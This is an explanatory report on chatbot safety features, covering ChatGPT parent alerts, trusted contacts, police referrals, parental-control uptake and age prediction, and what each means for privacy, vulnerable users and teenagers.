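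Asking for help can also expose a secret. Attackers have threatened to out transgender people and, in conservative regions, to leak a woman's chats with a man to damage her reputation. Someone blackmailed this way may be unable to ask her family for help because she is hiding the secret from them. An undocumented immigrant who reports a threat to the police has to identify herself to the authorities she has been avoiding.

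Even a confidential interview may not be safe. Bellini and colleagues note that researchers who learn of illegal activity or child abuse may have to notify the authorities, which can endanger activists and sex workers. Abusers can also force survivors to let them attend interviews. Studies may therefore underestimate these fears, because the most frightened people have good reason to decline an interview or say little.

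### Shared phones and chat histories

Many products assume that each phone or account belongs to one person. For *Your Protection is in Your Hands Only* (Umbach, Singh and Walker, 2023), a study by three Google researchers, interviewers spoke to 120 people in five countries between December 2021 and February 2022. Fifty of them shared a device with at least one other person:

| Country | People interviewed | Shared a device |
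|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 24 | 17 |
| India | 24 | 12 |
| Brazil | 24 | 9 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 6 |
| Philippines | 24 | 6 |

The researchers aimed to recruit at least a quarter of the participants in each country from people who shared devices, so these figures do not show how common sharing is. They cite an earlier study of 99 US households in which people sometimes borrowed each other's phones but none reported using a phone jointly.

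Many participants protected only parts of a phone. A woman in the Philippines gave her parents her PIN but kept separate passwords on her social media apps. A man in India let his younger siblings open his Facebook and Instagram but locked WhatsApp. One Egyptian man kept hold of his phone whenever he showed it to friends.

People were much less guarded with their partners. A Brazilian man rejected face unlock because he thought it would "create a distrust" between him and his wife, though he was not afraid of violence. He instead used a PIN that she knew, which could still keep out a thief. A survey that recorded only whether he locked his phone would count him as protected, even though his wife could open it.

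Participants rarely mentioned other adults monitoring them, although earlier studies of women in similar countries had documented it. The researchers had not selected people for being at risk, and most took part from home, where someone who was being monitored might not speak freely.

Umbach and colleagues suggest that companies should spend less effort persuading people that loved ones are a threat and should make help easy to find if a relationship breaks down. Stored chats make this difficult because a woman may spend years asking a chatbot about her health, money and marriage while she trusts her husband, and he may still have her PIN when she decides to leave.

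An account password offers little protection if the chatbot app stays signed in on a shared phone. A lock on the app would suit the way many of these participants already share their devices, though a relative might ask a woman why she had locked it. Temporary chats would leave less for a relative to find, but she would have to think of using one before asking a sensitive question.

Shared accounts create another problem. ChatGPT can use what OpenAI calls safety summaries to carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones. If a brother and sister share an account, his talk of suicide could affect the answers she gets or lead to an alert about the wrong person.

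### What triggers an alert and who receives it

OpenAI may contact a parent, a chosen adult or the police because of a ChatGPT conversation:

| Type of alert | Who agrees beforehand | What can trigger it | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alert | The parent and teenager, by linking accounts | A serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or a ban over violence | The type of concern and any action on the account |
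| Trusted Contact | The adult user and the contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | That suicide came up in a worrying way |
| Police referral | Nobody | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Potentially months of the user's messages |

OpenAI introduced **parent alerts** in September 2025, at first only for self-harm. An automated system looks for worrying prompts, and a small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. OpenAI has since added alerts for disordered eating, but only in ordinary chats, not in ChatGPT Work or Codex.

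On 13 July 2026, OpenAI extended its parent alerts to cover linked teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity. *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish version of OpenAI's announcement, says the alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, the parent first sees a notice about an "important update" to the child's account and can click to learn more. OpenAI says its review process for bans may differ from the one for self-harm and disordered eating.

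Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatgPT teen safety* that OpenAI is also working on a way to alert parents when it temporarily pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

None of these alerts includes the chat itself, but a gay teenager whose parent learns from one that he may be suicidal could still face questions he can't answer honestly without coming out. He can unlink his account to stop future alerts, but OpenAI will tell the parent. Like a survivor who changes a password, he may attract attention by trying to gain privacy.

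Trusted Contact gives the user more warning. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that if the automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and human reviewers see the conversation only after that. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. ChatGPT also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start that conversation. OpenAI's help page on parental controls describes no similar warning for teenagers.

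The invitation itself may put some people off. It gives the contact the user's name and email address and explains the role, so it may reveal, long before any alert, that she worries about her mental health. OpenAI sensibly recommends talking to the contact first, but this could be the hardest step for someone who has never told anyone she is depressed. An abuse survivor may also feel unable to name anyone but her partner, who could then use an alert against her.

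**Police referrals** do not depend on a protective setting. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag possible threats and trained staff who review them in context. Staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not stated a target, method and time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

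Other developers also report users. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic passed two Claude conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so.

A migrant who asks ChatGPT about immigration law has little reason to expect OpenAI to report her on its own initiative, because being undocumented does not meet the company's test for a referral. But OpenAI's policy on government data requests (2026) allows it to disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or physical safety. She could therefore reasonably avoid leaving a record even if she trusts the referral process.

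### The case for alerts

A Florida case shows how a referral to law enforcement can protect someone who has no setting to turn on. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and later threatened in his messages to rape and kill his 21-year-old former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. Officers checked on the woman, who had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He had also been harassing her directly, and she had saved screenshots.

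The man pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats. He received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison and a recorded conviction, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. The woman was the person at risk, and no privacy setting on her account could have revealed his plan.

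Staying silent can also be a mistake. OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025 but did not tell the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that its reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning. It later said it would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the killings.

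*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, argues that the law should require companies to report clear threats. It proposes an independent body of experts for difficult cases, so companies would not have to decide them alone. The article accepts that mandatory reporting might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not necessarily clear.

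A lower threshold for referrals could catch more dangerous people but also harm more people who pose no threat. After OpenAI passed information to the FBI, police in Brazil arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that his lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The records in the Florida case also lacked the replies, which could matter if a user was answering a question or continuing a story.

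OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many led to charges or turned out to be false alarms. It has promised a report on its safeguards in early 2027 but has not committed to including these figures.

The argument for alerts about teenagers is that they give an adult time to help. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Vidhya Ramalingam, who runs Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, says alerts let families step in early. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but says sending them is better than staying silent. The rationale for Trusted Contact is similar. The head of the American Psychological Association says social connection helps protect people in distress.

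### Could alerts make people hide their distress?

OpenAI's comparison between a false alarm and silence leaves out the conversations that people may avoid because they know about the alerts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 teenagers in serious danger would confide in a chatbot and the system would alert the parents of 60% of them. If all the teenagers still confided after learning about the alerts, 600 families would receive one. If 300 stopped confiding, 420 families would (0.6 × 700).

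The alerts would still reach 420 families that might otherwise have known nothing. But the other 300 teenagers would lose whatever help the chatbot had given them, including details of crisis lines. Some might talk to a friend instead, but others might tell nobody. The harm would be especially great if the teenagers who stopped talking to the chatbot were those with the most dangerous parents.

Some people may hold back for fear of a police visit, a fear that Kwesi and colleagues recorded. Some children may also hold back if a parent could be alerted. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's survey, some children told AI things they felt unable to discuss with anyone else. They could find such an alert especially worrying, but the survey did not ask whether it would change what they said.

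Some people might confide more because the tool can alert someone, such as the 18-year-old who wished for an AI tool that could notify an emergency contact. A person who can't start a conversation with her trusted contact may also find it easier to let ChatGPT start it.

Evidence that patients hold back from therapists when confidentiality has limits would make a similar effect plausible for chatbots, but could not show how large it is, because the two situations differ. Therapists promise confidentiality but may have to break it to protect someone's life. They can explain this at the first meeting and discuss with a teenager how to tell a parent. ChatGPT's reviewers have no such relationship with the user, and a teenager who linked accounts months ago may have forgotten that alerts exist.

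State surveillance is a weaker analogy. Warford and colleagues report that people in several countries where the government monitors the internet changed their behaviour online. But a government monitoring its critics is very different from a company telling a parent about a suicidal child, even if both make people careful about what they type.

People who fear alerts could refuse the feature, hide their distress while continuing to use ChatGPT, or move to another chatbot. Of these responses, only refusal would lower the alert's uptake. A teenager who kept his account linked but discussed his worst thoughts elsewhere would still count as protected. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that OpenAI has not said how well it detects teenagers who log out or give a false age. OpenAI has also not published how many families have linked accounts,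 how long alerts take to arrive or how often the system fails to send one when it should.

### Testing whether fear lowers uptake

The Brazilian who refused face unlock said he did so because he feared his wife would distrust him, but one person's explanation can't show that people with this fear generally use fewer protections. To apply the person test to Trusted Contact, researchers could ask adults whom they would name and how they expect that person to react, then check who completes the set-up. They would need to ask separately whether each adult has anyone suitable to name, so that they don't mistake loneliness for fear.

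Researchers would have to study women who live with their abuser separately from women who have left, since the first group may fear retaliation more and have less use for a new password. They would also need a safe way to question survivors, since a questionnaire on a shared phone could reveal that a woman was seeking help.

An experiment could show a randomly chosen half of its adult participants the exact wording of a Trusted Contact notification before they decide whether to invite someone. OpenAI publishes a sample on its help page. If people mainly fear that the contact will read their chats, seeing the short message should make more of them sign up. If they mainly fear that anyone will find out about their distress, the message should make little difference or discourage them from signing up.

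Randomly withholding alerts from suicidal teenagers would be indefensible, but OpenAI could learn from changes it has already made. When it added disordered eating to the parent alerts, the change affected only teenagers with linked accounts. OpenAI could compare how often linked and unlinked teenagers discussed eating problems before and after the change. If the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, a larger fall among linked teenagers would suggest that they had become more guarded. The fall could also mean that parents had stepped in and the problems had eased, so OpenAI would need to look separately at teenagers whose parents had never received an alert.

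## Parental controls that two people must accept

Security research is mostly about people who protect themselves, such as a reporter deciding whether to turn on two-factor authentication. When a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, the parent usually adopts the control, but the teenager is the person at risk and can refuse the link or end it later.

A parent and child can have different reasons for not accepting parental controls. A mother may never have heard of them, while her son knows what they do and doesn't want them. Better information might help the mother, but it might not change her son's mind.

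### Adding the teenager to the formula

If the parent makes the first move, uptake depends on five shares:

*uptake = parent aware × parent wants it × parent sends invitation × teenager accepts × link lasts*

Suppose teenagers in 1,000 families use a chatbot and the first three shares are 40%, 50% and 60%, as in the invented example of a restricted mode. The parents send 120 invitations. If 75% of the teenagers accept, 90 families link their accounts. If 80% of those links last a year, 72 families are still linked at the end of it, so uptake is 7.2%. Uptake would be 12% if no teenager refused and nobody ended a link.

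The teenagers who accept may not be the ones who need the controls most. Suppose 20 of the 120 invitations go to teenagers in serious distress. Ten of them accept, as do 80 of the other 100. The acceptance rate is still 75%, but the alerts can't reach the parents of half the distressed teenagers.

A teenager can also invite a parent. The first three shares then describe the teenager, and total uptake includes links made either way.

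The first share may be low because many parents don't know what their children do online. The Pew survey found a gap between what parents believe and what children report about chatbot use, and the eSafety Commissioner's *Balancing risk and reward* (2026) describes similar gaps in Australia.

### How linking works in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent selects "Parental controls" in the settings menu and enters the teenager's phone number or email address. The teenager receives a link and accepts the invitation. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager to only one parent at a time. If the parents have separated, the teenager has to choose one, and the other gets no alerts.

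Once the accounts are linked, the parent can change these settings:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Extra limits on graphic content, viral challenges, some kinds of roleplay and extreme beauty ideals |
| Improve the model for everyone | Off | Whether OpenAI may use the teenager's chats to improve its models |
| Saved memories | On | Whether ChatGPT can use saved details to personalise answers |
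| Voice and image generation (two settings) | On | Whether the teenager can use these functions |
| Network access and cloud browser (two settings) | On | Whether ChatGPT Work can go online to carry out tasks |
| Study Mode | Off | Whether new chats start in a mode that guides the teenager through a problem |
| Quiet hours | Off | A period when the teenager can't use ChatGPT |

OpenAI's help pages have given different defaults for training on a linked teenager's chats, and this one lists it as off.

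A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing else therefore gets alerts and the extra content limits, but no quiet hours, so a count of linked accounts would overstate how many families limit the hours a teenager can use ChatGPT.

The parent can't read the teenager's conversations or follow them in real time, and the teenager can't change the settings in the table while the link exists. Either can end the link at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. OpenAI also ends the link and removes parental controls when it identifies the teenager as 18 or older, and it notifies both of them. If it has misjudged the teenager's age, the parent has to send a new invitation after the error is corrected.

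Ending the link leaves ChatGPT's general teen protections in place, so the family mainly loses the alerts and the parent's control over the settings.

### Topics instead of alerts

Parents who use Meta's supervision can see up to ten topics their teenager discussed with its chatbot, Meta AI, in the past seven days, but none of the messages or replies, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The teenager can see the same topics. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, that the company was extending supervision from its social media apps to the separate Meta AI app. Parents worldwide will also be able to restrict what their teenagers do in that app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

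The topics are broad. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health and substance use, so a question about a sprained ankle could get the same label as one about drugs. Meta also lists every possible subtopic under a label, whichever one the teenager asked about. If a boy asks how to help a friend whose siblings ignore him, his parent sees "Relationships" and its subtopics, which include couples, relationship struggles and self-identity. Such broad labels help hide what a gay teenager asked, but they could also make a parent suspicious of a harmless question.

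A teenager might accept one company's parental controls and reject the other's. ChatGPT's controls can alert a parent to a crisis but share nothing about ordinary conversations. Meta's controls show parents a little about ordinary conversations every week by listing their topics. A girl who would welcome help in an emergency may not want her father to know that she asked about relationships.

Other developers have divided the decision between parent and child differently. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that told parents how long their teenager had used the app and which characters they had talked to, but the teenager had to add the parent's address. Later that year, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Google, which began offering its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, let parents switch it off without the child's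 agreement through Family Link, its service for managing a child's account.

### What the uptake figures count

OpenAI has not published how many families have linked their ChatGPT accounts, as Common Sense Media pointed out in August 2026. There is no published figure for supervision of Meta AI either. The nearest evidence comes from social media and surveys about parental controls in general.

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compiles the most precise figures, which come from lawsuits against Meta. An expert for the plaintiffs cited a statement from Meta that 0.38% of young Instagram users it believed to be in the United States were enrolled in supervision on 24 March 2025. Other experts for the plaintiffs cited internal figures showing that 0.15% of minors on Facebook were enrolled. Both figures come from Meta's own data, although the plaintiffs had a strong incentive to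 select unflattering numbers, and the companies they are suing say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence.

One of the expert reports also gives a much lower figure for Instagram, 0.0038% of users in March 2025. This may be a slip for 0.38%, which is 0.0038 as a decimal.

In May 2026, Meta announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* that the number of supervised US teenagers on Instagram had "more than doubled since last year", but it did not give the number. If the share was still about 0.38% at the start of that period and the number of young users stayed roughly the same, doubling would bring it to about 0.76% and tripling to only 1.14%.

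Snapchat's figure is older and somewhat higher. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million US teenage users had linked their accounts to a parent's.

Surveys of parents give far higher figures. According to a survey by Ipsos and the Family Online Safety Institute, an international non-profit, 47% of US parents were making full use of the parental controls available to them (Greenfield, 2025, in Fortune). In a study that Snapchat commissioned in 2025, 57% of Australian parents said they did not use in-app or online parental controls.

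| Control | Uptake | Denominator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts in ChatGPT | Not published | None | None |
| Supervision of Meta AI | Not published | None | None |
| Supervision on Instagram | 0.38% | Young users Meta believed to be in the US | March 2025 |
| Supervision on Facebook | 0.15% | Minors on Facebook | Not stated |
| Linked accounts on Snapchat | About 2% | US teenage users | January 2024 |
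| Full use of available parental controls | 47% | US parents surveyed | 2025 |

The 47% is more than 100 times the Instagram figure, but the need for a teenager's consent can't explain the whole difference. The survey covered controls on many devices, and parents may exaggerate how much they use them. A parent who sets limits on a seven-year-old's tablet counts as a user even if she has never supervised a teenager's Instagram account. Linking a chatbot account is more like supervision on Instagram than like setting limits on a tablet, so the Instagram figure is probably the better guide to use of ChatGPT's parental controls, though not a reliable one.

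Supervision may be rare in virtual reality as well. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate that the company's own data showed that people in VR "overwhelmingly don't use parental supervision tools".

The low figures do not show who prevents the link. The plaintiffs blame Meta for making parents and teenagers go through several steps to opt in. They also argue that teenagers could avoid supervision by using a second Instagram account. A family with one supervised account would count as protected even if the teenager mostly used an unsupervised one.

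It would also help to know how many invitations parents send, how many teenagers accept, and how many links each side ends. If few parents send invitations, the barriers are mainly on the parents' side. If many do but teenagers refuse, simplifying the parents' menu will achieve little.

Meta's doubling is also hard to explain without these numbers. One possible cause is that, since 2024, Instagram has required users under 16 to get a parent's permission, through supervision, before they loosen certain protections. This gives teenagers a reason to accept supervision, so some of the growth may come from teenagers who wanted fewer restrictions. Meta's simpler set-up, in which one invitation covers Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its VR platform, can't have caused the growth, because Meta announced both at the same time.

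### Why parents do not set controls up

Lack of awareness was a problem in Britain before chatbots had parental controls. Internet Matters, a British organisation that helps families with online safety, surveyed 2,000 parents of children aged 4 to 16 in June 2023. The parents' knowledge of safety tools varied, and controls on home broadband were the best known. A broadband filter can block a whole website, but it can't alert parents to a worrying conversation on a site it allows.

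Parent Zone's *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026) found that online services had many more parental controls than in 2023, and that the controls took less time to find and turn on. But some parents were still frustrated and sceptical. Services used different names for similar controls, and parents had little information about which tools existed or when they changed. A parent whose child uses four apps may have to learn four systems, even if each is quick to set up.

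Ofcom's *Behavioural audit of parental controls on gaming platforms* (2026), published on 1 December, covers set-up itself. Its behavioural researchers followed the steps a user takes to reach and use parental controls on four platforms popular with children. They examined how the design of these steps influences people's choices and compared it with best-practice principles. An audit like this can find a confusing menu or a badly placed button, but Ofcom would also need the platforms' records to find out how many parents give up there.

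In research for the UK government's *Parental Media Literacy*, parents said they were prompted to apply controls when a child got a first device or had a bad experience online. A child starting to use a chatbot may not prompt parents in the same way. A 14-year-old who has had a phone for three years can start using ChatGPT without asking anyone, and a parent may notice only when something goes wrong.

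Some parents avoid controls because they expect an argument. TechRound reported that many parents avoided setting up controls entirely because they feared upsetting their children. Its article covered Find the Right Words, a campaign by Internet Matters and the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 that helps parents turn on controls on phones, tablets and streaming services. Linking accounts in ChatGPT can make an argument more likely, because a parent can't do it without the teenager noticing. Even so, parents who don't ask because they expect a refusal may be wrong about their own child.

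Parents also have to weigh safety against a teenager's growing independence, a concern that came up in the government research. A parent who gives a 17-year-old more privacy than a 13-year-old may still have considered the risk.

### Families with fewer resources or greater needs

None of the uptake figures for supervision are broken down by family income, language or a child's additional needs, so the evidence on these differences is indirect.

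Skills matter as well as income, which went with more family conversations about chatbots in the Pew survey. The UK government's *The right moment for digital safety* found that parents with low digital inclusion needed help knowing what to do when a problem arose. Its participants were aware of the risks but remained passive, which the report called a "paradox of passivity". Teaching these parents that chatbots can be dangerous would add little to what they know. It might help more to have someone sit with them while they send the invitation.

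Language can limit what a parent learns even after the accounts are linked. Meta's more detailed information about the interests that shape a teenager's Instagram feed is available worldwide, but only in English. A parent who reads little English might have to ask the teenager to translate it.

Children with additional needs have more to gain from good controls and possibly more to lose from crude ones. Internet Matters (2026) uses this term for children who receive special educational support or have a condition that affects their daily life or requires professional help. In its 2025 survey of 1,270 British children, 421 had additional needs:

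| Experience reported by the children | With additional needs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| At least one kind of online harm | 79% | 63% |
| Frequent upsetting interactions such as bullying | 27% | 12% |
| Turning down chances to meet friends to stay online | 30% | 15% |
| Avoiding some apps, sites or games after bad interactions | 48% | 27% |
| Feeling safe online | 67% | 75% |

The children with additional needs also scored higher on the benefits of being online. In separate research, 42% of neurodivergent children said playing games on their devices helped them relax. If a child uses a chatbot to relax at bedtime, quiet hours could protect her sleep but remove something that calms her. Her parent may prefer to sit with her or set a flexible limit.

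Nearly half of the children with additional needs had protected themselves by avoiding something. This avoidance, like the distancing that Warford and colleagues found among adults, would not show up in figures for parental controls.

### Project MYST and compulsive use

Wider use of supervision would do little good if supervision did not help. Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year for Project MYST, the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends Survey. Lawyers for New Mexico obtained the unpublished study for the state's case against Meta, and jurors heard about it in early 2026.

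According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, one in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms. The researchers found no link between parental monitoring and teenagers' attention to their social media use or ability to regulate it, whether parents or teenagers reported the monitoring. The American Bazaar interpreted this to mean that parental controls and household rules made little difference to compulsive use.

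That goes further than the result supports. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified as a paid expert for New Mexico, told the jury that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who tried to manage their use. This pattern could hide a real benefit of supervision. If supervision cuts use by an hour a day, and parents supervise only the teenagers who would otherwise spend five hours online, not those who spend four, both groups will spend four hours and a survey will find no difference.

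The study also provides very little evidence about Instagram's own supervision tool. If enrolment was as rare among its participants as it was on Instagram in March 2025, only about four of the 1,000 teenagers would have been enrolled. In that case, most of the monitoring must have consisted of other things, such as rules about phones at dinner. To measure the tool's effect, Meta could offer enrolment help to randomly selected families and compare all of them, including those who declined, with families who received no offer.

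Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a separate Los Angeles trial that he was not familiar with Project MYST, although a document seemed to suggest otherwise, The American Bazaar reported. In May 2026, Meta described the growth in enrolment as a sign that families find its supervision tools useful. The growth shows that more families have tried the tools, but it doesn't show whether their teenagers have found it easier to stop scrolling.

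In August, Meta announced a deal with 51 attorneys general from US states and territories (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). The changes Meta agreed to include parental supervision features, time limits and a "school mode", according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026).

### When leaving a control off is good judgement

A parent who declines to use a control that doesn't work may have made a sensible choice. More than half of child safety features on social media don't work, according to a report covered in Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that no ChatGPT alerts arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

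An unreliable alert can also give parents false comfort. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100 linked teenagers is in serious danger and that there are no false alarms. If alerts catch 90% of the dangerous cases, a parent who receives no alert can lower her estimate of the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. If they catch only 10%, she should lower it to about 0.9%. In the second case, the lack of an alert is very weak evidence that her son is safe, and she would be worse off if it led her to stop asking how he was.

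The argument is weaker for the other controls that come with linked accounts. Quiet hours and the switch for image generation do not depend on the system recognising a crisis, so a parent who wants them could reasonably link accounts even if she does not trust the alerts.

Not every parent who leaves a control off has chosen to. A parent who has never heard of parental controls appears in the figures as unlinked, and so does one who read about the failed test and decided to talk to her daughter instead. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* reports little independently audited evidence of whether such tools work or how many people use them, so few parents could make an informed choice anyway.

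Sara Grimes and Riley McNair, who have spent years interviewing families, argue that the poor design of controls matters more than parents' lack of digital skill. MadeForMums quotes their complaint that controls "don't always work as promised" and force all-or-nothing choices that suit neither household rules nor a child's maturity. If they are right, developers would need to change the product, and a campaign to persuade reluctant parents would be aimed at the wrong people.

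Companies have an incentive to prefer the campaign. The LSE study found that parental controls and other tools for users were the largest area of change at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat from 2024 to 2026, whereas default protections were the largest in earlier years. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online and worked on the research, says this shifts responsibility back onto children and families. The criticism is fair if optional tools replace built-in protection, though a parent can want both.

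### What teenagers might accept

In another Internet Matters survey, 44% of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 felt they spent too much time online. Some of them might welcome quiet hours, particularly if they could help choose the times.

Children also have reasons to resist parental controls. In the 2025 survey, 83% said that being online was important for keeping in touch with friends and family, and one 14-year-old girl said she used social media to talk to people she had met at scout camps. A limit that seems minor to a parent could cut a child off from her friends. Chatbots may matter less for friendships, but children who use them to discuss subjects they can't raise with anyone else could also lose something by accepting a link to a parent's account.

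These surveys did not measure whether children would accept an invitation, which may depend on how the parent asks. Meta advises parents to look at the list of topics with their teenager so that it does not seem like an attempt to catch them out. A teenager who helped set up the link may also be less likely to end it.

Whether a teenager accepts the link may also depend on what comes with it. In ChatGPT, a teenager who wants a parent to set quiet hours also has to accept a link that turns on safety alerts by default. OpenAI could let the parent and teenager agree to quiet hours first and decide about alerts separately. More teenagers might then accept, but those who left alerts off could include the ones in most danger.

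## Age checks and the people who avoid or fail them

A teenager can refuse to link his ChatGPT account to a parent's, but he can't stop OpenAI from predicting his age. People face age checks whether or not they want them, so uptake is a poor measure of how well the checks work. Better measures are how many people complete the check, how often it gets their age wrong, how many give up and how many avoid it.

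These outcomes can overlap. An adult who closes a website when it requires her passport has abandoned the check, and if she then finds a site that doesn't require one, she has also avoided it. A child who enters a false date of birth both completes the check and avoids it.

### Declared, predicted and verified ages

| Kind of check | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Enter a date of birth | A child can enter a false one |
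| Predicted | Nothing | The system needs time to observe the user, and it can misjudge adults and children |
| Verified | Take a face scan, show an identity document, or use a record such as a credit card or phone contract | Some people can't or won't do it |

A face scan only estimates a person's age. To stop 17-year-olds from passing as adults, many services set a "challenge age", most often 21, and ask anyone who looks younger for further proof. For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom studied 32 services and found that just under two-thirds of those using face scans had a challenge age. The policy lets fewer children through, but it also sends many people aged 18 to 20 to a second check, even when the scan estimates their age correctly.

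Predicting age from behaviour requires the least from users but takes the longest. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rules it out as a way to enforce a minimum age, because a child has to join and use a service before the system can estimate their age. ChatGPT admits teenagers, so OpenAI uses prediction mainly to decide which version each user gets. A 14-year-old who claims to be 25 could still spend some time in the adult version. OpenAI tries to prevent this by applying the safer version when it lacks information or isn't confident about a user's age, but some test accounts registered as adults were never moved to the teen version.

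### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026. The system considers conversation topics and hours of use, and according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it also considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI does not explain how much weight each signal has, so if the system took a teacher who asks about homework every evening for a pupil, she could not tell why.

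If the system classifies an account as under 18, the account stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits graphic violence and other sensitive content, much as parental controls do. It also reminds users more often to take breaks (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI shows no ads in these accounts, so some adults may be happy to stay. The content limits could matter much more to a human rights researcher who uses ChatGPT to translate testimony about torture.

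An adult whose account moves to the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can ignore them and keep using the teen version. If she contests the age prediction, the company Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only her date of birth or an estimate of her age. Once she verifies her age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

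In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. It now warns on its help page that verification is not available for every account. Adults can verify at any time if a new age prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but others have to check whether they have the option. Because of a bug in the mobile apps, some people see the option but can't use it.

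Mistaking a teenager for an adult is harder to correct than the reverse. If ChatGPT starts treating a 15-year-old as an adult, she can report that she is under 18 and verify her age. Her parents can't do this for her, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to submit a selfie that would end her access to it.

Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compares ChatGPT's system to YouTube's. The consequences of a mistake vary between chatbots. An adult whom Character.AI mistook for a minor would lose open-ended chats, the app's main function. Claude is for adults only, so an adult mistaken for a minor could lose the whole account.

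### An invented example of the errors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors. Its age-check system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90 minors and misses 10. It also flags 45 adults (0.05 × 900), so a third of the 135 people it flags are adults, even though it classifies 95% of adults correctly.

The result depends on how cautious the system is and how many minors use the chatbot:

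| Invented case | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| More cautious: catches 95% of minors, flags 10% of adults | 95 | 5 | 90 | 49% |
| Original system, but only 20 of the 1,000 users are minors | 18 | 2 | 49 | 73% |

The more cautious system catches five more minors and wrongly flags 45 more adults. In the last case, the system is as accurate as the original, but most of the people it flags are adults because so few minors use the chatbot.

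A developer that counted only successful appeals would underestimate these errors. If 30 of the 45 wrongly flagged adults in the original example verify their age, 10 accept the teen version and five leave, the developer will see 30 mistakes and might conclude that it wrongly flags 3.3% of adults, when the true figure is 5%.

### What is known about real errors

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect", but neither its launch announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. Ofcom's evidence is indirect because it comes from 32 pornography, social media and dating services, which may differ from chatbots in who uses them and why. Ofcom did not choose these services as a representative sample.

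On average, these services judged 57.8% of the people who completed a check to be adults or above the challenge age. The other 42.2% included children whom the check correctly stopped, adults who looked younger than the challenge age, and adults whose age the check got wrong.

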